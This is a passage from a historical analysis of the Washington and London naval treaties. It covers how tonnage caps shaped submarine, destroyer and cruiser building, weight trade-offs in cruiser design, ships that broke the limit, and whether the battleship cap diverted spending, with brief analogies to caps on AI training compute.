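| Italy | 53 | 14 |
| France | 52 | 47 |

France was the only power with nearly as many submarines on the way as in service. It was also building heavily in other types. In July 1930 the British navy minister told Parliament that France had about 153,000 tons of warships under construction or on order, compared with 69,000 for the whole British Commonwealth (Hansard, 1930).

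The United States had the most submarines, with 122, but built the fewest new ones. Nearly all of its submarines came from programmes older than the treaty, and it began only three between 1922 and April 1930. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval Race* (1938), the country had still not started six submarines and twelve destroyers of its 1916 programme when a new legislative procedure for approving ships came in. Yet in 1925 the General Board opposed any new limits on cruisers, destroyers or submarines. Braisted explains that the board thought such limits would favour Britain, which had more overseas bases and merchant ships.

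The most useful tonnage figures are those the Admiralty gave Parliament in June 1935 (Hansard, 1935). They cover British, French and Japanese ships less than twelve years old, so they exclude the wartime fleets but include five years of building after the London treaty. The averages in the table are the listed tonnage divided by the number of ships.

| Navy | Destroyers complete | Total tons | Average tons | Submarines complete | Total tons | Average tons |
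|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 59 | 80,179 | 1,359 | 37 | 45,624 | 1,233 |
| France | 51 | 92,586 | 1,815 | 68 | 62,804 | 924 |
| Japan | 50 | 73,168 | 1,463 | 46 | 59,474 | 1,293 |

France had another fifteen submarines under construction, which would bring its modern force to 78,869 tons. That was short of the 90,000 tons it had demanded in 1921, though counting older boats would have narrowed the gap.

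France reached the treaty's gun limit with the submarine Surcouf, begun in 1927, which carried two 8-inch guns and a small seaplane on about 3,000 tons. The French navy intended it to attack merchant shipping far from home and built only one.

Japan's first large cruising submarines, begun in the early 1920s, followed a German wartime design and could travel more than 24,000 nautical miles at 10 knots, easily enough to reach the American coast and return. The navy planned to use them to wear down an American fleet as it crossed the Pacific, before a battle in which Japan would have fewer battleships. Among the submarine programmes, this is the strongest case for diversion, because the capital ship ratio gave Japan a direct reason to want more submarines. However, the 1922 survey suggests that Japan was planning a large submarine force anyway, which weakens the case.

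The case for diversion is much weaker for France and Italy. Both could have laid down new battleships in 1927 and 1929, and neither did. The 1930 treaty preserved their right to build this unused tonnage later (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*). The Spectator's *Bankrupts and Battleships* attributes their choice to the view that torpedo craft suited weaker powers and that bombers could sink slow battleships. It adds that neither country had laid a battleship keel, which was true until France began *Dunkerque* in December 1932. The cap cannot have pushed French and Italian money out of battleships while both countries had unused battleship tonnage.

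### Large destroyers

The 10,000-ton limit was so far above the size of any destroyer that it had no effect on destroyer design. A rival could always outclass a big destroyer by building a bigger one, which it could not do with a treaty cruiser.

A typical British or American destroyer from the end of the war weighed between 1,100 and 1,200 tons and had four guns of 4 or 4.7 inches. France built much larger destroyers, which it called contre-torpilleurs. The American survey of June 1922 already listed six of them at 2,400 tons each, though when completed they weighed about 2,100 tons by the treaty's measure and had five 5.1-inch guns. The next group, begun in 1927, weighed about 2,400 tons and had 5.5-inch guns. Italy responded with twelve large destroyers of the Navigatori class and the four small 6-inch cruisers of 1928, so the French destroyers also added to cruiser building.

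Japan started the Fubuki class in 1926 and eventually built 24 destroyers of this type. They weighed about 1,750 tons and carried six 5-inch guns and nine 24-inch torpedo tubes. The guns had enclosed mountings, which protected the crews from spray and splinters. The British A class, begun two years later, weighed 1,350 tons and carried four 4.7-inch guns and eight 21-inch torpedo tubes.

Neither Britain nor the United States tried to match these ships in the 1920s. The United States had more than 250 destroyers left from its wartime programme and began no new ones until 1932. Britain had insisted in 1921 on complete freedom to build ships that could hunt submarines, but between the signing of the treaty and 1928 it began only two destroyers, both prototypes.

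## More fighting power from each counted ton

Diversion moves money out of a capped category. A navy could also stay inside the category and build a better ship with the same tonnage. This is an efficiency gain, meaning more capability from each unit of whatever a rule caps. For a treaty cruiser, the unit was a ton of standard displacement. An AI developer makes the same kind of gain by training a better model with the same amount of computing.

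When a cap on one type of ship diverted building to another, the powers could cap that type as well. When designers fitted more armour into a 10,000-ton cruiser, the powers could only lower the limit, and designers could then look for more weight to save.

Moving weight around inside a ship does not make it more efficient. *Machinery Weights in Modern Warships*, a British engineering paper written after the treaty, makes this point about two equally well-designed 10,000-ton cruisers with the same speed and protection. If one has more guns, its designers must have given up something harder to see, such as durable engines or fast-loading guns. This holds for ships of the same date, but better engines and materials can make a later ship superior without that sacrifice.

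### What a turret or an inch of armour cost

Two French cruisers show how designers divided up the tonnage. Both had eight 8-inch guns and a nominal standard displacement of 10,000 tons.

| Part of the ship | Suffren, begun 1926 | Algérie, begun 1931 |
|---|---|---|
| Armour | 940 tons (9%) | 2,620 tons (26%) |
| Four twin 8-inch turrets | 710 tons (7%) | 880 tons (9%) |
| Machinery (estimate) | 1,850 tons (18%) | 1,730 tons (17%) |
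| Hull, equipment, ammunition, stores and the rest | 6,500 tons (65%) | 4,770 tons (48%) |

The figure for Algérie's armour comes from Navypedia, and the turret weights come from NavWeaps. The machinery row applies a British rate to the French engines, about 46 pounds of cruiser machinery per horsepower, calculated from figures in *Machinery Weights in Modern Warships*. Suffren had 90,000 horsepower and Algérie had 84,000. Algérie's machinery may have been lighter than this estimate, since Wikipedia's *French cruiser Algérie* attributes part of the ship's extra armour to lighter machinery. The last row is the remainder, so it includes any errors in the others. Some of its decrease may also reflect how weights were classified, because plates that both strengthen a hull and stop shells can count as either hull or armour.

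These weights give an estimate of how much speed Suffren would have lost with a fifth turret. The turret weighed 177 tons. Its shells, at 150 per gun and about 270 pounds each, added 36 tons, not counting propellant or armour. To save 213 tons in the engine rooms, the designers would have had to give up about 10,400 horsepower. The power a ship needs rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so Suffren would have lost about 1.3 of her 32.5 knots. The real loss would probably have been smaller, because power rises even faster than the cube near top speed.

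Thicker side armour added comparatively little weight. Suffren's belt, the strip of armour along the side, was 2 inches thick and a little over 8 feet high. Steel an inch thick weighs about 41 pounds per square foot, so one more inch along 250 feet of each side would have added about 75 tons and slowed the ship by less than half a knot. A fifth turret weighed as much as almost three extra inches of belt. An extra inch of deck armour, 60 feet wide and over the same length, would have weighed about 270 tons, which helps to explain why most early treaty cruisers had thin decks.

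Designers made many such trade-offs. According to *Historical Review of Cruiser Characteristics, Roles and Missions* (Sims, Bosworth and colleagues, 2005), the Admiralty first wanted 33 knots from the Kent class, and its chief designer meant to leave out the side armour. They compromised on 31.5 knots and an inch of plating. France cut the power of its cruisers from 120,000 horsepower in Duquesne to 90,000 in Suffren, which at the British rate freed about 600 tons, and put weight into protection. The later ships of the Suffren type had still more armour but half as many torpedo tubes.

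The change from Pensacola to Northampton was closer to a true gain. Pensacola's ten guns needed four turrets of two designs, while Northampton's nine fitted into three identical ones. Giving up one gun saved the US Navy a turret and the armour around it, and allowed a higher bow for rough seas.

### Five cruisers compared

Designers intended all five of these classes to be 10,000-ton ships, or their governments declared them as such.

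| Class and year begun | Standard tons as built | Main guns | Belt (inches) | Horsepower | Speed (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kent, 1924 | 9,750 to 9,870 | 8 | 1 (plating only) | 80,000 | 31.5 |
| Myoko, 1924 | 10,940 | 10 | 4 | 130,000 | 34 to 35 |
| Pensacola, 1926 | 9,100 | 10 | 2.5 to 4 | 107,000 | 32.5 |
| Zara, 1929 | 11,680 | 8 | 5.9 | 95,000 | 32 |
| Algérie, 1931 | 10,000 | 8 | 4.3 | 84,000 | 31 |

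Britain used the Kents' tonnage to build a high, strong hull for long ocean voyages. The table leaves this out, and on its figures the Kents appear to have the least fighting power per ton. Royal Museums Greenwich's *HMS Kent (1926); Warship; Cruiser* calls them apparently inferior to foreign cruisers of the same size, but Myoko and Zara were not the same size.

Algérie's figure of exactly 10,000 tons is probably the design weight. A set of construction plans, *Algérie* (1930), describes the ship as a protected cruiser of "10 000 t W" (the W presumably stands for Washington), but the plans don't establish what the finished ship weighed.

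Pensacola, the oddest case, came out about 900 tons under the limit, almost as much as the weight of all Suffren's armour. Sims and colleagues explain that the designers estimated weights cautiously, and that the navy began building the Northamptons before it understood the error. Those ships came out about 600 tons light. A newspaper report from after 1930, *Show New Cruisers Well Protected*, puts the shortfall at about 1,000 tons for each of the first eight ships. The US Navy had been so afraid of exceeding the limit that it offered builders bonuses for saving weight. Officers called the thinly armoured ships tinclads. The ships were also uncomfortable at sea because their low weight made them roll quickly and deeply. Early in 1931 Salt Lake City rolled hard enough to break its topmast.

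Whether extra armour or larger guns made a better ship also depended on the kind of fight a navy expected. In 1931 the U.S. Naval Institute complained that designers had given up speed for guns and protection, and that the resulting cruiser could neither catch a 33-knot light cruiser nor survive near a line of battleships. The Institute thought a ship with nine to twelve of the faster-firing 6-inch guns could win at short range.

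### How designers saved weight

The best-documented savings came from machinery. Kingcome (1949), in *Marine Engineering in the Royal Navy*, reports that the British Hawkins class of the First World War got 39 horsepower from each ton of main engines and boilers, while a modern cruiser of the 1940s got 75. For a ship of 80,000 horsepower, that would cut the weight of this machinery from about 2,050 tons to 1,070, saving nearly a tenth of a treaty cruiser's permitted tonnage.

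Hotter steam at higher pressure carries more energy, so smaller engines and boilers can do the same work. British ships used steam at 220 pounds per square inch in 1922 and 300 by 1928, and large ships used 400 by 1939. Engineers also replaced many small boilers with a few large ones. They even curved the boiler tubes in a way that let a ship carry fewer spares, which Kingcome gives as an example of how far they went to meet the treaty's demands.

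Britain's progress with ship machinery was slow because it had few places to test it ashore. In 1930 it tried steam at 500 pounds per square inch in the destroyer Acheron, which used a quarter less fuel than its sister ships. The high-pressure turbine kept giving trouble and the navy had no money to fix it, so Britain went back to improving its machinery in small steps.

Pushing existing machinery harder saved much less weight. According to *Machinery Weights in Modern Warships*, destroyers burned 30 to 40 per cent more oil than cruisers for each square foot of boiler surface. This saved about a pound per horsepower, or 2 per cent of the machinery's weight, and the boilers wore out sooner.

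Hulls became lighter too. Shipbuilders normally bolted armour onto a finished hull, so it added weight but little strength. In the small cruiser Arethusa, completed in 1914, Britain riveted a belt of high-tensile steel into the hull, where it stopped shells and stiffened the ship. High-tensile steel is stronger than ordinary shipbuilding steel, and for armour less than 4 inches thick it worked almost as well as specially hardened plate. Japan used the same method in the small cruiser Yubari, which it began in 1921, and then in the Furutaka class. Electric welding eliminated the rivets and overlapping edges between plates, and aluminium replaced steel in parts that carried little load. American designers in the early 1930s estimated that better steel and frames running along the hull would free 280 tons for armour.

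Some of these savings weakened the ships. The early American treaty cruisers vibrated badly at high speed, and firing all three guns of a turret together could damage the hull. Several Japanese ships had more serious failures of stability and strength in 1934 and 1935.

Navies would have adopted many of these techniques anyway. Arethusa was at sea eight years before the treaty, and power stations used hotter steam than warships did. But Kingcome writes that the treaty made saving weight the Royal Navy's first priority in machinery, even ahead of technical efficiency.

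The treaty's measure also left out fuel, so ships weighed more at sea than their counted tonnage. A Kent-class cruiser carried 3,200 to 3,400 tons of oil, according to Navypedia. According to fuel data in *Cruisers, Heavy (CA)*, the Pensacola class averaged 13,100 tons at sea in 1941 and 1942, about 4,000 more than its standard displacement, though some of the difference was equipment added after completion.

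Because the treaty's tonnage count left out fuel, designers had a reason to prefer light engines to economical ones. Kingcome says British engineers designed machinery to be most efficient at full power, because this kept it light. Ships rarely steamed at full power, and a heavier design would have used less oil at ordinary speeds. The lighter engines left more of the counted weight for guns and armour, but they did not necessarily make the ship better for its total weight, including fuel.

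American designers also put drinking water in the rear of the gun turrets to balance the weight of the guns. Sims and colleagues suggest that this water could fall outside the treaty's measure, but the treaty text counts fresh water for the crew. The arrangement probably still saved a little weight, because the ship had to carry the water anyway and could use it in place of a dead counterweight.

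### Ships that broke the limit

The Zaras were 1,680 tons over the limit, and the Japanese Myoko and Takao classes were over by 940 and 1,350 tons. Sims and colleagues give all these figures without citing a source. They support their figures for American ships better, by comparing the ships' designed and delivered weights.

Italy almost certainly knew that the Zaras would be too heavy. The excess was nearly twice the American error in the opposite direction, and more than the total weight of Suffren's armour. Sims and colleagues write that the Italian government simply did not admit it, and that the Zaras were probably the first case of outright cheating on cruisers. Japan's Myoko had entered service over the limit two years earlier, so that claim can be right only if the Japanese excess began as a mistake.

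Japan may have exceeded the limit by mistake. Its designers had already underestimated the weight of the Furutaka class, although those ships stayed below 10,000 tons. Sims and colleagues say that the authorities liked the Myokos so much that they refused any reduction in the Takaos, which were even heavier. This cannot fully explain the Takao design, because Japan began the first two in 1927, two years before Myoko entered service. But by the time Japan completed them in 1932, it must have known that its large cruisers were overweight. Sims and colleagues also claim that Japan exceeded the treaty limits by as much as 30 per cent, but the excess in their own figures for these two classes is 9 and 14 per cent.

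Britain went over the limit later and by less. In the second half of the 1930s it added armour, hangars and anti-aircraft guns to the Kents, which *Allied Warships* puts at 10,300 tons shortly before the war.

Other navies had no reliable way to check a ship's displacement. An Office of Naval Intelligence data sheet lists the guns, horsepower and speed of the Zara class, but still gives the standard displacement as 10,000 tons. The treaty also set no penalty for an overweight ship.

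These excesses distort comparisons between designs. Part of Zara's advantage over a Kent came from at least 1,800 extra tons, but a navy that compared only declared figures would have credited the whole advantage to Italian engineering.

### Deutschland

Germany was not a party to the Washington treaty, but the Treaty of Versailles, which the Allies imposed on it in 1919, limited replacements for its old battleships to 10,000 tons each. In 1929 Germany began building Deutschland, with six 11-inch guns in two turrets. By the cube rule for shell weight, a salvo from Deutschland weighed almost twice as much as one from a Kent. The British called Deutschland and its two sister ships pocket battleships.

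The ship seemed to get far more from 10,000 tons than any treaty cruiser, and much of the difference came from its speed of only 26 knots. At 26 knots, Britain's Kents would have needed about 45,000 horsepower instead of 80,000. At 46 pounds per horsepower, that would have freed about 720 tons, slightly more than the weight of Suffren's four turrets. A Washington power could also have traded speed for armour, but not for 11-inch guns, which would have made the cruiser a capital ship.

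German engineers made some real gains with Deutschland. They welded much of the hull, and diesel engines gave the ship a range of about 10,000 miles. But it was overweight, at a usual estimate of about 10,600 tons, and its sisters were heavier. The American Division of Naval Intelligence (1942) still listed Deutschland at 10,000 tons standard and 13,483 in normal condition.

The U.S. Naval Institute suggested in 1931 that Deutschland might be the answer to the treaty cruiser. Only seven battlecruisers could both catch and outgun a treaty cruiser, and there were about ten times as many treaty cruisers. Deutschland could outgun a treaty cruiser but was too slow to catch one that fled. In December 1939, one heavy and two light British cruisers fought its sister ship, Admiral Graf Spee, to a standstill.

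### How fast the gains came

The battleship Queen Elizabeth gives the clearest measure of progress in machinery, because Britain replaced its engines with new ones of the same power. Kingcome gives the weight of the machinery as 3,080 tons in the original design of 1914 and 1,570 tons after the rebuilding that finished in 1940. Power per ton therefore grew by about 2.6 per cent a year, a rate that compounds to nearly 50 per cent over fifteen years.

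The gain for a whole ship was much smaller, since machinery made up less than a fifth of its weight. If all of Suffren's machinery had improved at that rate for fifteen years, it would have weighed about 600 tons less. Adding the 280 tons that American designers expected to save on the hull gives about 880 tons, or 9 per cent of the ship's weight.

French designers seem to have made larger gains in less time. Algérie had 1,680 tons more armour than Suffren, begun five years earlier, and according to Navypedia a better hull shape prevented any loss of speed. The difference equals 17 per cent of Algérie's tonnage, though some of it may reflect a different way of counting armour, and some came from correcting the first designs. American designers also improved on their early designs, by using tonnage they had left unused in their first eight ships. Neither navy could repeat that kind of improvement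 every five years.

Better design therefore freed an estimated 9 to 17 per cent of a treaty cruiser's weight over about fifteen years. This was a large amount compared with the armour on the early ships. On Suffren, 880 tons would have nearly doubled the armour and 1,680 tons nearly tripled it. The number of guns hardly changed.

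## Did the battleship cap cause the cruiser race?

In 1922 the five navies' only cruisers with 8-inch guns were armoured cruisers from before the war. By April 1930 the navies had 48 new cruisers with 8-inch guns complete or under construction. A common explanation is that the powers still wanted to compete at sea, so they spent on cruisers what they could no longer spend on battleships. The dates fit this explanation, but they also fit others, such as the need to replace old cruisers whatever happened to battleships. To show that the cap caused the race, a historian has to estimate what the navies would have built without the cap.

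### The diversion ratio

A cap's diversion ratio is the increase it causes in uncapped building divided by the decrease it causes in capped building. Suppose a navy would spend 100 units a year without a treaty, including 70 on battleships. A treaty that limits battleship spending to 20 units would free 50 units a year. The same ratio could describe a cap on training compute.

| Outcome | Battleships | Other ships | Total | Diversion ratio |
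|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 70 | 30 | 100 | |
| Full diversion | 20 | 80 | 100 | 50 ÷ 50 = 1 |
| Partial diversion | 20 | 45 | 65 | 15 ÷ 50 = 0.3 |
| Zero diversion | 20 | 30 | 50 | 0 ÷ 50 = 0 |

The ratio can also exceed 1 if rivals keep building more cruisers in response to each other's. It can be negative if a smaller battle fleet needs fewer cruisers to scout for it.

Nobody can observe the first row, so the same spending figures are consistent with different ratios. Suppose the navy spent 70 on battleships and 30 on other ships in the year before the cap, and 20 and 45 afterwards. The ratio appears to be 15 ÷ 50, or 0.3. If the government was short of money and would have cut battleship spending to 40 anyway, the cap caused a fall of only 20, and the ratio is 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75. If the navy also needed to replace old cruisers and would have spent 45 on other ships anyway, the cap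 caused no rise and the ratio is zero.

### The case for diversion

In *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, Costlow (2022) argues that limiting one kind of weapon shifts competition to others. He relies mainly on two naval historians, Stephen Roskill and Sadao Asada. Roskill concluded that the Washington conference had ensured a large increase in the size and armament of cruisers. Asada wrote that Japan led the world in heavy cruiser design in the treaty years, and that its navy intended the ships as substitutes for battleships. In Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012), Michael Krepon writes that the treaty "re-channeled" competition into heavy cruisers and submarines, and calls the ten-year holiday in battleship building a fiction.

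Asada's point is about motive, and Japan had a good motive to build cruisers because it had accepted a 60 per cent ratio in battleships. Its shipbuilding also fits Asada's point. Japan gave up six unfinished capital ships and had begun twelve 8-inch cruisers by the end of 1928.

*Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation, 1927-1936* (Hall 1982), an Oxford thesis that draws on British and American government files, also offers some support. Hall writes that the powers were not yet competing in auxiliary vessels in 1921, which is one reason they found it easy to leave those vessels out of the treaty. By 1926 they were competing in cruisers.

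Roskill's judgement is narrower than the claim Costlow uses it to support. A navy can build larger cruisers without building more of them or spending money meant for battleships on them. Krepon overstates his case about the battleship-building holiday. Apart from the two that the treaty allowed Britain, the five powers began no battleships until the end of 1932.

Another of Costlow's lessons weakens the argument. He holds that arms control usually ratifies cuts that governments have already decided to make, and he cites the battleship cuts of 1922 as an example. If he is right, the treaty itself freed little money for cruisers, though it could still have steered naval rivalry towards them.

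### The case against

Cruisers had begun to grow before the treaty. At the end of the war most displaced 3,000 to 5,000 tons and had 6-inch guns, according to Hall, but Britain was already building the much larger Hawkins class and the United States was preparing to follow. Hall explains that cruisers meant for fighting other cruisers were under the same pressure to grow as battleships had been. Japan had also designed its Furutaka class before the conference met.

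Navies were not competing to build cruisers in 1921 because most had so many ships left over from the war that their main problem was manning and maintaining them. As those ships aged, navies would have ordered new ones with or without a battleship cap. The United States had built no cruisers during the war and was short of modern ones, so it had a separate reason to build.

Britain had its own reason to build cruisers, because the Admiralty wanted 45 of them to protect trade routes. It expected twelve to be refitting or refuelling at any time, which left about one for every 2,500 miles of an 80,000-mile network. Hall doubts that Britain needed so many. Submarines had done far more than surface raiders to threaten Britain with starvation, and destroyers were the defence against submarines. But even an exaggerated requirement is evidence against the claim that the battleship cap diverted competition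 into cruisers, if the Admiralty would have set the same requirement without the cap. Beatty was already arguing in November 1921 that Britain's need for cruisers did not depend on the strength of other navies.

The treaty may even have held back cruiser building. The Admiralty tied part of its cruiser requirement to the number of capital ships, so a smaller battle fleet needed fewer cruisers. Hall also writes that the British and American governments expected further naval agreements and saw little point in building ships that the next conference might abolish. Britain cut its cruiser programme in 1927 and 1929 partly in the hope that other countries would do the same.

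Officers also disagreed about whether a treaty cruiser could replace a battleship. In 1931 the U.S. Naval Institute called treaty cruisers abnormal in a battle fleet, no better than smaller cruisers at scouting and worse at breaking up torpedo attacks. It thought the only reason to build an unarmoured 8-inch cruiser was to hunt 6-inch cruisers on the trade routes. A navy that held this view had little reason to spend money on treaty cruisers that it could no longer spend on battleships, but Japan evidently did not share it.

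### Would the powers have built the battleships?

The diversion ratio depends on how much battleship building the treaty prevented, and the three largest navies were already under pressure to cut back before the Washington conference.

Hall reports that the British navy spent £334 million in the last financial year of the war, and that Parliament approved £157 million for the next year and £84 million for 1920-21. The figure for 1921-22 was about the same. In 1919 a cabinet committee had proposed a ceiling of £60 million, even if Britain could not reach a naval agreement with the United States. Beatty held out for more, and later wanted eight new capital ships over two years, costing £84 million, as much as the whole navy cost in a year. The government gave him £2.5 million to start preparatory work on four. Gamble notes in a dissertation that scholars generally emphasise economic weakness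 when explaining why Britain accepted naval parity with the United States.

Japan's naval budget had grown much further. It rose from 85 million yen in 1915 to 484 million in 1921, almost a third of all government spending, according to John Maurer's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* in The National Interest. That year the economy shrank by an estimated 8 per cent or more. Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister, had championed a fleet of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers. But when the American invitation came, he said there was no chance of building it and that he wanted to scrap the plan, according to Costlow.

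The United States could best afford to continue building. A month before the conference, President Harding told a friendly journalist that if the other powers refused to agree, the United States would race them. It is less certain that Congress would have paid for this. In December 1920, Senator William Borah had proposed that the three powers halve their naval building for five years, and his campaign won wide public support. Congress eventually passed his resolution for a conference, but the Senate also added money to the naval budget as part of the bargain.

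Without a treaty, all three countries would probably have finished some of the ships and abandoned or delayed others. The American programme was the most likely to survive, so the treaty probably prevented more battleship building in the United States than in Britain or Japan.

### What each navy gave up and what it built

The cap cannot have caused more cruisers than the navies began. If each power would otherwise have finished its battleships and started no others, its diversion ratio is therefore at most the tonnage of the cruisers it began divided by the battleship tonnage it gave up.

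Tonnage is a reasonable substitute for money here. If Beatty's eight capital ships had averaged 43,000 tons, like the four that Britain had on order in 1921, they would have cost about £244 a ton. A County-class cruiser cost about £218 a ton in 1929, though prices had fallen by then.

| Navy | Unfinished capital ships given up (tons) | 8-inch cruisers begun, 1922 to April 1930 (tons) | Upper limit on the ratio |
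|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 553,000 | 100,000 | 0.2 |
| Japan | 255,000 | 108,000 | 0.4 |
| British Empire | 102,000 | 147,000 | 1.4 |
| All three | 910,000 | 355,000 | 0.4 |

The first column shows the capital ships each country had in hand in 1921, minus those it kept and, for Britain, minus the two new ships it built in place of its original four. The cruiser figures use design or declared weights.

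These limits depend heavily on the assumption about battleships. If the three powers would have abandoned half of this tonnage anyway, every limit doubles. If they would have started more battleships during the 1920s, as Japan planned to, the limits fall. The ratios also leave out destroyers and submarines, so they are not limits on total diversion.

Even so, the American figure does not fit well with large-scale diversion into cruisers. The United States gave up more than half of all this battleship tonnage and started no new cruisers for over four years. President Calvin Coolidge left the last three of the eight cruisers authorised in 1924 out of his budget for 1927, but Congress restored the money. Hall attributes the pressure on Coolidge to the British and Japanese lead in new cruisers. By Braisted's account, the American programme grew to 23 heavy cruisers only after talks with Britain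 and Japan failed in 1927. Eight of the ten ships started by April 1930 were started in 1928 or later, and the government had funded five more for 1930, according to Hansard (1930).

The American ships therefore look more like a response to foreign cruisers than a way to spend money saved on battleships. They would still count as diversion if the battleship cap had caused Britain and Japan to build those cruisers, because the ratio includes indirect effects.

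Britain, by contrast, started more cruiser tonnage than it gave up in battleships, so diverted battleship money cannot explain all the cruiser building unless rivalry also led Britain to spend extra. Replacing old cruisers and protecting trade are simpler explanations.

Japan has both a plausible motive and a plausible ratio. But even Japan's figure of 0.4 is a maximum, which would be right only if Japan would have built no 8-inch cruisers without the treaty. It would probably have built at least the two Furutakas anyway.

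France and Italy both left battleship tonnage unused, so the cap did not force them to build cruisers instead. They could still have been responding to other countries' ships.

### The number of cruisers

Two answers given to the British Parliament make it possible to count pre-treaty cruisers as well. Hansard (1925) lists the cruisers each navy had laid down since the Armistice of November 1918, and Hansard (1930) lists those with guns of up to 6.1 inches. The table combines both lists with the 8-inch-gun cruisers begun by April 1930.

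| Navy | Cruisers begun, November 1918 to February 1922 | Cruisers begun, February 1922 to April 1930 |
|---|---|---|
| British Empire | 0 | 15 |
| United States | 10 | 10 |
| Japan | Up to 13 | At least 12 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Italy | 0 | 9 |
| Total | Up to 23 | At least 56 |

The 1930 answer includes eight small American cruisers, while the earlier answer implies ten. The 1930 figure probably leaves out two begun in the last weeks of 1918.

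The total number of cruisers begun rises from 23 to 56, but the second period is two and a half times as long. The five navies began up to 7.1 cruisers a year before the treaty and at least 6.8 a year after it. The set of countries building cruisers changed more than the rate did. Only the United States and Japan were starting cruisers before the treaty, while all five powers were doing so afterwards.

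The result for Japan depends on how many of its thirteen small cruisers it began before February 1922, which neither answer gives. If Japan began all thirteen before the treaty, its rate fell from about four cruisers a year to one and a half. The difference in tonnage is smaller. Assuming the small cruisers averaged 5,000 tons, Japan began about the same cruiser tonnage per year in both periods if three of the thirteen came after the treaty. If more than three did, the yearly tonnage rose.

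A steady rate of building does not rule out diversion, because the rate might have fallen without the cap. The years before the treaty are also a poor baseline, because Britain and France started no cruisers then and some increase was likely once Britain's wartime ships began to age. The counts are consistent with some diversion in Japan, but they do not show that the treaty increased the number of cruisers the five powers built.

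### The size of cruisers

The evidence that the treaty made cruisers larger is much better. The 48 ships with 8-inch guns averaged about 9,700 tons by design or declared weight, roughly twice the size of a typical wartime cruiser. There is also direct evidence of the cause, since the British Admiralty dropped a plan for cruisers with 6-inch guns when it learned that other navies were building up to the treaty limits.

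Hall says the Washington limits almost exclusively determined the design of the heavy cruiser, which seems to conflict with his account of cruisers growing before 1922. Both can be true if navies were already moving towards bigger cruisers and the treaty set the size at which they stopped. Without a limit, some navies might have built smaller ships for longer, while others might eventually have gone well beyond 10,000 tons, as they had before the war. The treaty probably raised the average size of cruisers in the 1920s and limited the size of the largest.

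The limit on each cruiser explains most of this, rather than the cap on battleships. A treaty that set the same per-ship limit on cruisers and left battleships alone would have given navies much the same reason to build 10,000-ton cruisers with 8-inch guns. The cap contributed indirectly, because the powers agreed on the cruiser limit partly to protect it. But larger cruisers alone are not evidence that money moved out of battleships, and Roskill's judgement can be correct even if the diversion ratio was close to zero.

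### Total naval spending

If navies had spent everything they saved on battleships on other ships, total spending would have been the same as without the treaty. Some evidence suggests it was lower. Takahashi Korekiyo, who became Japan's prime minister during the conference, told the Japanese parliament that because of the conference the country could cut military spending and keep a small surplus, according to The National Interest. Takahashi was defending a policy he favoured, but he plainly did not intend to let the navy spend the whole saving on other ships.

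Britain laid down its fifteen 8-inch cruisers between 1924 and 1928. At 1929 estimates, they would have cost about £32 million in total, whereas Beatty had wanted to spend £84 million on battleships in two years.

The shortage of work in British shipyards is evidence that total building fell. Hall writes that naval orders in the 1920s were too few to support the private yards, so some turned almost entirely to merchant ships and others closed. The makers of guns and armour did worst, and Vickers-Armstrong ended up as the only supplier. Their decline is weaker evidence, because a treaty cruiser needs much less armour and much smaller guns than a battleship, so they would have suffered even if all battleship building had been diverted to cruisers.

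It is harder to establish how much of the fall in spending the treaty caused. Hall's British budget figures and Maurer's Japanese ones stop at about the time of the treaty. Even complete budgets for 1922 to 1930 would not show what governments would have spent without a treaty. Britain had cut its naval budget by three-quarters before the conference met, and its cabinet was looking for more savings. The treaty probably did more to reduce spending in the United States, where Congress was still voting money for the capital ships in the summer of 1921.

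## Extending the limits to cruisers: Geneva 1927 and London 1930

In 1922 the powers based their battleship caps on the fleets they already had. They tried to cap cruisers at Geneva in 1927 and at London in 1930, but by then each navy had built a different kind of cruiser fleet. The Geneva conference failed. The London conference limited total cruiser tonnage for Britain, the United States and Japan, but not for France and Italy.

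### Why cruisers were harder to cap than battleships

*The British Government and the Naval Disarmament Conference in Geneva (1927)* (Szudarek, 2014) reproduces an official British count of the three largest cruiser fleets in February 1927.

| Navy | Cruisers built | Total tons | Average tons | Building or funded | Projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Empire | 48 | 238,400 | 4,970 | 14 | 9 |
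| United States | 32 | 269,425 | 8,420 | 5 | 13 |
| Japan | 33 | 195,601 | 5,930 | 6 | 4 |

The United States had more cruiser tonnage than Britain, but most of it was in ships from before the war, and only ten of its cruisers were modern. Freezing the modern fleets would have kept the United States far behind, while agreeing on equal totals would have required either Britain to scrap useful ships or the United States to build many new ones.

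Tonnage was also a worse measure of strength for cruisers than for battleships. Most battleships were of similar size, so two battleship fleets of equal tonnage were roughly equal in strength. Cruiser fleets of equal tonnage could be very different, because the United States, with few overseas bases, wanted large ships that could cross the Pacific, while Britain wanted many ships to cover its trade routes.

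### The opening positions at Geneva

President Calvin Coolidge invited the other four powers to a new conference in February 1927. France declined because it wanted a single limit on each navy's total tonnage and feared having to accept equality with Italy in smaller ships, as it had in battleships. Italy then declined too, and both countries sent only observers. The Admiralty had insisted that France and Italy take part, but it agreed to go ahead without them. Time magazine expected their absence to rule out any serious limit on submarines or on the ships that hunted them.

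The three remaining governments held no preliminary talks. The Admiralty had been secretly preparing its own naval conference, and it kept its proposals from the Americans so that it could take the initiative on the opening day. Admiral Jones, an American delegate, had spoken to British officers over the winter and believed that they accepted the 5:5:3 ratio for every type of ship. According to Szudarek, the officers had made an exception for the number of British cruisers.

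The conference opened on 20 June. The table gives each delegation's position on cruisers in the first days.

| Delegation | Total wanted | Types of cruiser | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 250,000 to 300,000 tons each for itself and Britain, 150,000 to 180,000 for Japan | One class, up to 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns | 5:5:3 for all cruisers |
| Britain | 70 cruisers for itself, about 600,000 tons | 15 of 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, 55 of up to 7,500 tons with 6-inch guns | 5:5:3 for the large ships only |
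| Japan | No new programmes, and a low total | Willing to accept two classes | About 5:3.5 with each of the others |

The British delegates revealed the figure of 70 cruisers only on 28 June. Britain's ambassadors in Washington and Tokyo learned of it from the press and other diplomats. The American delegates were dismayed, because they wanted equality with Britain and would have to build to 600,000 tons to get it. But the American plan, Szudarek reports, would have cut the British to about thirty cruisers if they built them all at 10,000 tons.

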